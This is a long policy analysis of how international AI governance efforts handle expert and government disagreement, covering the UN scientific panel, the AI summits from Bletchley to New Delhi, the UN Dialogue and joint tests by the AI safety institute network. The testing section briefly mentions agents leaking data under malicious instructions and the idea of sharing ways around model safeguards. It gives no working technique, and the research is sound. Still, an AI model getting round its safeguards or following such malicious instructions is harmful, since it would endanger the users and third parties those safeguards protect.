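According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. This lets people with very different views work on the same document. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts. Neither has to endorse every sentence, but readers can't tell from the report which sentences, if any, either of them rejects.

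### Three months at the UN panel

The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the 40 seats on its scientific panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. Ukraine abstained and said that the Russian nominee's links to Russian state institutions raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Two Americans serve on the panel despite the US vote, because members don't represent their governments.

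The vote put governments' objections on record, but panel members have no comparable procedure for recording disagreements with one another. The UN General Assembly's founding resolution required members to disclose conflicts of interest but included no rule on consensus, voting or dissenting views. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague resolution instead.

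The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed an alternative design with notes of dissenting opinions. If an advisory council could not reach consensus on the final report, it would have approved the report by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could have blocked a sentence. When the new members were appointed, the British delegate urged them to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it.

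In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous") and note that no member has to endorse every point. They had little time to record their disagreements. They first met in March 2026 and finished the report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

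The members describe their mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. They do this best for forecasts of economic growth, which they put side by side:

- Conservative estimates say that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years.
- Intermediate estimates say that it will raise economic output by 5% to 7% over the same period.
- In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

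They also cite a survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters, but they explain the respondents' disagreement in a footnote that few ministers will read. The respondents' forecasts stayed far apart even when they all assumed the same pace of AI improvement, so most of the disagreement was about how the economy will absorb AI. A government can use this to decide what kind of evidence to collect.

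The report is less careful about jobs. In one American study, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members call this difference evidence that the same technology has different effects in different institutions. That may be right, but the studies could also differ because of their data or methods, and the members could have described the dispute instead of offering one explanation. In the last chapter, they acknowledge that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about AI's effect on the labour market.

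The members contradict themselves on elections. In the main chapter on evidence, they write that there are documented cases of deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) heavily influencing elections. Fifteen pages later, they write that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections and that others dispute this. A reader who saw only the first statement would think the claim was settled.

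The final chapter lists seven areas in which the panel does not yet have the evidence to draw confident conclusions, including productivity, biological weapons and the effectiveness of regulation. The members don't say whether they disagree about any of them. The executive summary reports no disagreement among experts on any subject, including the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The critics in Tech Policy Press asked the panel to publish what it counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to label the strength of its evidence, as the IPCC does. The panel could do this before its first full report, due in 2027, because it has begun to publish short thematic briefs, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

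### What reaches the summary

| Assessment | Last word on the summary | How the summary shows disagreement | Other places for a minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, by consensus | Confidence levels, ranges and, in 2021, an extreme outcome outside the likely range | Chapters; a record of differing views on request |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Sentences that describe opposing positions on some questions | Main text; footnotes or an appendix for advisers |
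| UN panel's preliminary report | The panel's members | No split reported | Some passages and footnotes in the main text; a general disclaimer |

The International AI Safety Report's procedure is the best at showing the range of expert opinion to a minister who reads only the summary. Governments can't delete sentences they dislike, and the writers must report where and why experts disagree. But the procedure depends heavily on the chair, who could leave a minority view out of the summary because it seemed foolish. An adviser who objected would get a footnote. The IPCC's procedure depends less on any individual, and its labels better convey how strong the evidence is, but they seldom show who disagrees about what.

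Agreement between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's assessment should also count for less than it seems to. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel, which repeatedly cites the report as evidence. A minister who found the same conclusion in both summaries might mistake it for independent confirmation.

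The UN panel could do better than either model with little extra effort. Its members don't need any government's approval for what they publish, and they have no duty to find wording that everyone accepts. Before drafting, they could privately answer a short list of disputed questions, then print the counts in the summary with the main reason for each view. For example, they might report that 22 members think current tests would miss a dangerous ability, 11 think the tests would catch it and 7 feel unable to judge. A minister could read such an entry in under a minute.

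## The record of the AI summits and the UN dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Scientists writing an assessment can explain in the text where they disagree, but governments at the AI summits have mostly published a declaration and a list of those who endorsed it. The lists have grown from 28 countries to 89 in just over two years, but the declarations now contain less that a country might object to.

### Bletchley and Seoul

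The British government invited about 150 people to Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the first day, they discussed the risks of advanced AI in closed round tables. The government published the Bletchley Declaration that same day, but officials had settled its wording in the weeks before, so the discussions cannot have shaped it.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No government at the summit refused to sign, but disagreement surfaced outside the meeting. In a speech in London that day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued that harms AI was already doing, such as a faulty algorithm cutting off someone's health care, deserved as much attention as future catastrophes. More than a hundred civil society groups and experts had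 signed an open letter criticising the summit as a closed event.

On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, who supported testing new models with governments before and after release. China was not in that group. The two documents show that the United States and China had agreed on a description of the problem but had no joint plan for dealing with it. They don't show whether China declined to join the testing plan or the British government left China out.

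The Seoul summit of May 2024 was smaller. Ten countries and the EU endorsed a declaration after a leaders' video session. The next day, 27 countries and the EU endorsed a ministers' statement. China attended the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement. This drew far less attention than the refusals in Paris nine months later.

The companies' promises in Seoul were easier to check than the governments' texts. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Some missed the deadline, and those that met it set different thresholds. Requiring each signatory to write its own document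 reveals differences that a joint text hides.

### Two refusals in Paris

France's summit in February 2025 was much larger than the earlier ones, with more than a thousand participants and speeches by leaders in an open plenary. The preparations were more private. Officials from India and France chaired a working group on AI governance that met for seven months and included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it aimed "to identify points of consensus".

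About 60 countries, including China and India, then endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told the plenary that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The British government pointed out that it had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

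The Americans thought the summit was heading towards too much regulation, while the British complained that the text lacked substance. The list of endorsers shows only that both countries are absent, so readers know the reasons only because both governments chose to give them. The British gave theirs in a sentence or two.

### Counting the signatures in New Delhi

Tens of thousands of people attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that India expected to release the declaration on Friday 20 February, but its government told reporters it had held the text back for a day to gain as many signatories as possible. News reports gave different numbers of signatories, and the official text accounts for the differences.

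| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 86 | Countries that had endorsed by 21 February |
| 88 | The same 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency |
| 89 | 87 countries, after Bangladesh joined, and the same two organisations |
| 91 | 89 countries, after Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, and the same two organisations |

India's technology minister gave the first two figures on the day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The third comes from the numbered list attached to the official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026), and the last from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), published on 24 February.

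Three countries therefore joined after the summit had ended. Their signatures show that they found the text acceptable, but not that they took part in any debate about it. India's state broadcaster nevertheless described the total as a "broad-based global consensus" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, so roughly 30 attended and did not endorse. Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the New Delhi list. They may have objected to something, not sent anyone, or not had time to clear the text at home. India published only the names of the countries that endorsed, so nobody can tell which of these happened.

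### What 91 endorsers agreed on

The endorsers of the New Delhi declaration include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. A text they all accept is unlikely to contain much that any of them would dispute. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In six places the governments "take note" of something, such as a charter for spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers, which commits them to nothing. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "governance" or "human rights".

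On the dangers of AI, the governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Two years earlier, 26 of them had signed the warning about catastrophic harm. The wording probably became milder because India wanted a text about development and as many signatures as it could get. The models had become far more capable in the meantime, so it is hard to believe that the governments had all stopped worrying.

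The day before the declaration's release, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States then endorsed the declaration. On the central point, this doesn't meet the definition of performed consensus, though it looks like it, because the declaration has no sentence about global governance. It mentions "international cooperation" and promises to respect national sovereignty, both of which Kratsios could accept. It leaves out that other endorsers want the governance he rejected.

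The declaration does fail the test on access. Its endorsers recognise the importance of affordable AI resources "critical to enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to several of the other endorsers, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, and had no plans to stop when it endorsed the text. A reader from one of those countries would be right to think the sentence doesn't describe American policy, though an American official could reply that recognising the importance of access still allows exceptions.

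The British endorsement is odd in a different way. Britain refused to sign in Paris, saying the text was unclear on governance and weak on national security, yet the New Delhi text contains nothing on governance and only one vague sentence on national security. The British government may have changed its priorities, wanted to avoid embarrassing India, or had reasons in Paris that it did not mention.

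Khaleej Times quoted two contrasting reactions to the result. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that governments would build binding ones on them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called them "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as evidence that the industry had approved the text.

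The evidence favours Kak on the content, but it is less clear that she is right about the reason. On the day of Kratsios's speech, the United States also signed a bilateral declaration with India that promised an approach friendly to "entrepreneurship and innovation", so it may have signed the summit text mainly as a courtesy to a new partner.

The summit's most public disagreement was between two company executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who would not hold hands on stage.

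### Was Paris a failure?

Many people regarded the Paris refusals as a failure, and there is a good case for that view. The countries that declined to sign are home to many of the leading AI companies, so a statement without them had little chance of affecting what those companies do. Governments that want to ignore a future agreement can now point to two respectable precedents. Even a weak agreed text gives officials and campaigners something to hold a government to later, which is roughly Russell's argument about New Delhi. A public refusal can also harden a position, since a government that has explained why it won't sign may be embarrassed to sign the next time.

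The opposite view is that Paris was the most informative summit of the series. A signature is evidence of agreement only if some governments that disagree would refuse to sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the governments at a summit agree with the text and always sign, and that a share *s* of the others sign anyway. The probability that a given signatory agrees is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*s*). If 40% of those who disagree sign, it is 71%. If 95% do, it is 51%, barely above the 50% one would assume without the list of signatories. A refusal, on these assumptions, always reveals disagreement. The New Delhi text, which governments could sign with almost no consequences, must be close to the 95% case.

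The second view is more convincing about Paris than about what followed. Other governments learned from the refusals that the United States would oppose even a non-binding text that pointed towards international regulation, and that Britain wanted more about security. They could have designed the next meeting around those two disputes. Instead, India produced a declaration that avoided both, and the United States and Britain signed it. If hosts respond to a refusal by removing whatever caused it, each refusal makes the next text less informative.

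The Paris summit also revealed little. Neither government said what wording it would have accepted, so nobody could tell how close an agreement had been. China had stayed off the Seoul list with even less explanation. The Paris refusals were useful because the governments gave reasons, and would have been more useful if the statement had included those reasons.

### Two days of speeches in Geneva

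The first UN Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, had no text to sign. Delegates mostly made speeches. A moderator or co-chair called speakers from a list during the three plenary segments for government statements. According to the United Nations, the four thematic sessions ran two at a time, with the safety session at the same time as the one on human rights, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

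In January the Center on International Cooperation, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), had warned against "two days of scripted national statements in plenary format". Some of that was unavoidable with so many delegations. If each of the 163 national delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have lasted more than eight hours. Two of the three government segments totalled three and a half hours, enough for 70 such speeches and no replies.

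In the last plenary, the panel format discouraged argument even among people without instructions. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, shows the moderator putting a different question to each panellist, so nobody had to answer anyone else. One panellist, who works with technology companies, said that entrepreneurs' first reaction to governance is that it might slow them down. The next said that international human rights law provides the common framework and that "we should say that out loud". The moderator did not ask the obvious question of whether companies would accept that framework if it did slow them down. She closed by saying that a recurring theme was that no single institution or sector could deal with these issues alone.

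### Who mentioned human rights

Governments' written statements reveal more than the sessions did because they can be compared directly. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, makes this comparison. The scholars found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. Türkiye, Japan and a group of governments that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

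That conclusion is probably right for some of these governments, but an omission is weak evidence. China, Japan and Türkiye had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the protection of human rights. Japan usually supports such language and may have used its few minutes for something else. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 but differed from the group's agreed text, and the group's statement did not show this difference. A joint statement by more than a hundred countries is also negotiated, and presumably leaves out what they could not agree on.

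The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces. The statements support some of these areas much better than others.

| Area of convergence | Positions that support it | Positions that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's promise, weighed against its risks | Almost any government could accept this | Those who weigh the risks differently can all accept it too |
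| Divides in computing power, skills and capacity | Access to AI was the recurring theme of the statements; governments ranked capacity-building first | Most other groups ranked safety first |
| Human rights, in particular the protection of children | The EU, Australia and Uruguay on rights; the G7 leaders on children | Several statements omit human rights |
| Cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet | China calls the UN the "main channel" | The United States rejects global governance |

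The third area of convergence combines the protection of children, which had broad backing, with human rights in general, which several governments left out of their statements. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and in June the G7 leaders had adopted a call for a safer digital space for minors. The co-chairs put human rights in the same sentence as child protection, and so presented both as areas of convergence. Had they listed the two separately, readers could have seen that the support was for child protection.

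The summary may or may not pass the test for performed consensus, depending on how one reads its claims. The co-chairs wrote only that they had observed "emerging" convergence, and an omission in a speech doesn't contradict that. The fourth area is harder to defend, because the summary calls for stronger international cooperation to bring approaches to AI closer together, and the American government had rejected global governance outright five months earlier. But the co-chairs carefully described the UN as a "convening platform", which is much less than the main channel that China wants, and an American official might not object to a place for meetings.

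The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the summary as identifying convergences to build on and "gaps still to close". Everyone may want a gap closed, so a gap is different from a disagreement, in which one side would resist what the other proposes. None of the four areas includes a government's name or a position that another government opposes, so the governments' own statements remain the better guide to who disagrees with whom.

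According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, five civil society coalitions wanted the co-chairs to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas of convergence contain no prohibitions. Leaving them out of a list of what participants agreed on is defensible, since many governments would refuse at least one of the five. But a separate list of proposals that had both support and opposition would have been just as accurate. The coalitions also asked that people who can't get the floor have another way to contribute, which suggests that some participants did not get to speak.

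After the meeting, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) made the agreement sound firmer than the co-chairs had, reporting that the Dialogue itself "has called for" a global governance system. Guterres and other speakers had called for one, but the Dialogue adopted nothing. Doing without a negotiated text did not prevent Xinhua from attributing a collective opinion to the meeting, and the co-chairs could not correct that impression until two months later.

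### What a prepared speech reveals

A prepared speech is a good record of what a government is willing to say publicly. Officials at home have usually cleared every sentence, so the priorities in it are the government's own. Because the UN publishes the statements, researchers can compare them from year to year. If Japan mentions human rights in 2027, for example, that may reflect a change in its priorities.

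Speeches are a poor guide to how strongly a government holds a view or what it would give up for it. Delegates choose their own subjects, so two governments may appear to agree because neither mentioned the point on which they differ. They also write their speeches before hearing anyone else's, so they can't include the replies that would show where an argument is weak. Germany's minister spoke for his country and also endorsed the EU's statement, as EU members normally do. Readers can tell from this that 27 governments accept the EU's position, but not which of them had wanted something else.

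Tanner and colleagues summarise, without names, a private discussion held two weeks after the Dialogue. Several participants were moderately pleased with the Dialogue, and more than one thought it was the first real chance for governments of developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the talk at the Dialogue abstract. Both views can be right, because a government that no summit had previously invited gains from having three minutes to speak in front of all the others, even if nobody answers.

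The Dialogue also avoided the question that most divided experts, which was whether companies should slow the development of AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that researchers and executives were arguing about this in public by September, but none of the four areas of convergence addresses it.

### The United States and China in the summer of 2026

The American and Chinese governments both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. That summer, their differences showed mainly in the organisations they were building and the rank of the people they sent.

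The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, to the UN Dialogue, where she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and the emphasis to be on capacity-building, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), a Xinhua report. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He did not say who was doing the coercing. Diplomats would have understood him to mean the United States, but a citizen reading the transcript might not, and no American had to respond.

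Each government also gathered its own supporters. In late June the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach, and the initiative itself grew to 24 signatories. In July China hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. China presents the organization as a way for countries to build their own capabilities, rather than an exclusive club.

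Joining one of these groups is more informative than signing the New Delhi declaration, because a government may lose something by joining. The member lists give a fair idea of which power each government leans towards. But the members of each group may become more extreme in their views, as the like-minded groups in Colorado did. Some participants in the private discussion worried that the two initiatives together would lead the rest of the world to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

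Those participants were blunter than anyone in the Geneva plenary. Some said the Chinese organisation offered more optics than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. Several asked what Pax Silica, the American project, had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. Two research institutes, one American and one European, hosted the discussion, so most of the views on the Chinese project came from outsiders. But participants also criticised the American project, which few allied governments would do publicly.

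They also noted an agreement that had not come up in the speeches. Chinese AI law uses the same risk categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and harm to society as a whole. The two governments may therefore agree more about what could go wrong than about who should make the rules. The participants disagreed about how far this agreement extends. Some thought that Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only when they saw evidence of AI with general human abilities, while others thought that recent American actions and new models had already begun to change their minds.

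## The network of AI safety institutes

Officials in the institute network discuss a narrower subject than the delegates at the summits and the UN Dialogue. They focus on how to measure what an AI model can do and how often it behaves badly. When two institutes get different results, they can compare their code and run the test again, which ministers can't do when they disagree about global governance.

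### How the network works

The ten members meet alongside larger events, such as the Paris summit in February 2025 and the machine learning conferences in San Diego that December and in Seoul in July 2026. They hold technical workshops there, some with companies and outside researchers. Between meetings they test models together and write guidance for other testers. Britain, the coordinator for 2026, leads the guidance work.

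The network's members don't negotiate a political declaration. The closest they came was a technical statement on risk assessment, which the European Commission says the EU and Britain coordinated for the founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Because members don't have to collect signatures, they have less reason to weaken a text. Technical officials can also leave a question open without seeming to have lost an argument.

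The officials still work for governments. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Besides discussing science with other members, its staff will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

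### Same model, same questions, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Their specialists met weekly, wrote down every setting they chose and compared results. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) gives the scores on two public tests.

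| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths problems, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, with some unanswerable questions | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's score was more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed both, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores.

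The gap of more than nine points in reading comprehension had a different cause. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it only basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. No team had made a mistake. The Americans had measured what the model could do with careful prompting, while the others had measured something closer to what an ordinary user would get.

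A government worried about misuse needs the first figure, because an attacker will also work on the prompts. A company buying a chatbot may care more about the second. The teams discussed the merits of each method and suggested reporting the range of scores instead of choosing one. The exercise therefore let them tell an error from a difference of purpose, which participants in a summit debate often can't do.

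### Scores that depend on judgement

Later exercises covered behaviour that is harder to mark than a maths problem. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network published in February 2025. It covered ten languages, and the Korea AI Safety Institute listed among its findings that the scoring was inherently subjective.

The third, published that July, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, without the United States. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information worked:

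1. The institutes adapted tasks from public tests and translated them into eight languages. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.
2. Singapore ran two models on all the tasks and recorded every step they took.
3. Two other models judged whether each attempt was safe.
4. Staff at the institutes judged the same attempts. The organisers kept the models' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human judges, a change that participants in the previous exercise had suggested.

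The human judges disagreed with one judging model on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. They also disagreed with each other. Some thought an agent's behaviour was harmful where others saw no harm, and some marked unclear cases as impossible to judge while others gave a verdict anyway. One hard question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. The answer depends on how much one values privacy, so debugging can't settle it.

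Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree on ambiguous tasks before marking. This would make the scores easier to compare, but the results would no longer show the disagreement unless the organisers kept everyone's first verdicts.

Some disagreements were about what a score meant. One model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English, by eight points. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi answers, argued that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, not safer. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Korea found that larger models were generally safer, except for one that did worse on fraud than its smaller version. Its staff suggested two explanations, one of them an error by the judging models, but did not choose between them.

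The third exercise was less useful than the pilot for comparing institutes, because the members mostly divided up the work. In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU and Australia started with the same settings, then each changed different ones. The joint report also contradicts itself, and none of its many contributors caught the error. The analysis shows one model doing worse when testers increased the randomness of its answers, but the list of key findings names the other model.

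An institute that doesn't run a model can't produce its own score to challenge another institute's. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues add that the documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

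No later exercise by the whole network was found, but the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up one result together. The third exercise had suggested that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, so the two institutes tested agents on 12 routine office tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the tests.

### Two lists from San Diego

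After the San Diego meeting, the members published separate lists of what they agreed on and what they had left open. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, contains eight "consensus areas" and five "open questions".

Several of the consensus areas are hard to dispute. Members agreed, for example, that evaluations "should be done for a reason" and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Other areas reflect what the institutes had learned from testing together. Members agreed that evaluators should measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on their purpose. That is a sensible answer to the reading comprehension gap in the pilot. They also agreed that tests should cover different languages and cultures.

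The open questions are more interesting, but they differ in kind:

- Should evaluations use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to real harm? Some participants pointed out that evaluators don't always set out to measure risk.
- What should evaluators do first when they lack money, staff and time?
- Which methods and results should they publish, and which should they keep secret because they could help someone misuse a model?
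- How flexible should report templates be? Participants had agreed that templates were useful but "did not reach consensus" on this point.
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems, including the software around a model?

The questions about priorities and AI systems seem to be unfinished work, since nobody appears to have defended a competing answer. All sides recognise that secrecy involves a trade-off. There was a real but fairly small disagreement over templates.

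Risk models come closest to a dispute with clear sides, but the British post doesn't attribute a position to any institute. The EU and CAISI might disagree. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their most advanced models, so EU officials need to connect test scores to possible harm. CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards and may be content to measure capabilities. The split may instead have been between governments and companies, since the post says the open questions came out of discussions between members and the AI industry. The post also doesn't explain the reasons for the disagreement or list any cruxes.

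### What became of the open questions

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside testers who run existing tests with automatic scoring. Individual institutes published their own answers to some of the open questions in a series of posts.

| Question from San Diego | A member's own answer | The joint guidance |
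|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The EU AI Office wrote a post on the risks that evaluators test for | Mentions "threat models" once, without answering the question |
| Priorities | France: decide first what decision the results will inform, then start with quick tests | Still calls this an open question |
| Secrecy | Canada: publish by default, but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards | Suggests keeping test questions or answers private so that developers can't train on them |
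| Report templates | Canada: useful, but they must stay flexible | Does not cover them |
| Whole AI systems | Singapore: test under realistic conditions, with the system's own tools and safeguards | Covers only models |

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes the French, Canadian and Singaporean answers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the full Canadian post, mentions the EU's. The question about secrecy saw the most progress, although the Canadian institute says evaluators are still debating how much test data to withhold. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also ends with open problems, such as how to compare results from systems that people use in different settings.

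When a single institute signs a post, readers know who holds the view, which they couldn't learn from the San Diego list. But the institutes mostly answered different questions, so readers can't see whether any two of them disagree. If an institute that doubted the value of risk models had also posted about them, readers could have seen whether there was a dispute.

The members also made agreement easier by choosing a narrow subject. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, of AI agents, of how likely a model is to misbehave and of how much it helps people carry out a task. It also excludes how to interpret results, including which scores should worry a government. The members list these exclusions openly and say they may cover some of them later, with agents next.

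The United States had a strong influence on the text, which builds on a NIST draft and refers readers to it throughout. NIST had already said in February that the "preliminary consensus" reflected many of CAISI's efforts. That may only mean that CAISI had done the most work, but controlling the first draft gives a member influence over the text in a technical body too.

### A name without "safety"

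In December 2025, the members adopted a new name for the network that no longer includes the word "safety". The UK government said the new name reflected the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". The trade publication MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

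The new name arguably describes the work better. Even in the pilot, the members used maths problems to study testing methods, and Singapore and Korea kept testing agents for data leaks after the change. But officials also use a name to judge which subjects belong on the agenda. The open question about risk models is partly about whether the network exists to find dangers or to measure performance, and the new name favours measurement. The joint guidance does too, since it mostly covers tests of capability and presents testing as a way to support "trusted adoption".

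The public record doesn't show an open debate among the members. According to the British press release, the San Diego meeting "confirmed" the change, which suggests they had settled it beforehand. The release doesn't say who proposed the new name or whether anyone objected. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, while the institutes of Singapore, Korea, Canada, Australia and Kenya kept it. This may mean that some members were less keen on the change, or only that they saw no need to rename themselves. The members published a list of their open questions about how to test AI, but not one about what the network is for.

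### Who is outside

China and India are not among the network's ten members, and Kenya is the only African member. Most of the ten are rich countries, and many are American allies, so they probably find it easier to agree than a wider group would. The "international consensus" in the title of the British post is a consensus among these ten members only.

Governments would be more willing to share sensitive findings in a small network than in a forum open to every state. The Canadian institute suggests, for example, that evaluators could share ways around a model's safeguards with trustworthy bodies such as the network's members, but not with the public. But this also makes membership a mark of trust, and it is hard to imagine China joining soon, given CAISI's aim of countering authoritarian influence.

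The gaps in membership also affect the tests. The third exercise covered Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu without an institute from China or India, and Singapore's staff wrote the Hindi analysis. An Indian institute might have questioned which tasks mattered, as Kenya did by adding its own task on fraud. A Chinese institute might have judged some of the Mandarin answers differently, but it would take a joint test to find out.

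## Choosing formats for a summit and for the institute network

Summits and institute network meetings need different formats because the institutes can settle some disputes by running a test, and ministers can't. For each of the eight choices organisers make, the table shows what tends to suppress dissent, what brings it out, and how well the evidence applies to governments.

| Format choice | What suppresses dissent | What brings it out | Evidence | How far it applies to governments |
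|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | A room of like-minded people | Mixed groups that include people who sincerely disagree | Hidden-profile experiments; citizens in Colorado and Finland | Well to technical staff, less to ministers, who can't change position in the room |
| Speaking order | A leader who states a preference first; opening statements | Evidence before positions, and the chair's view last | Groupthink and hidden-profile experiments | Well to working groups, hardly at all to prepared speeches |
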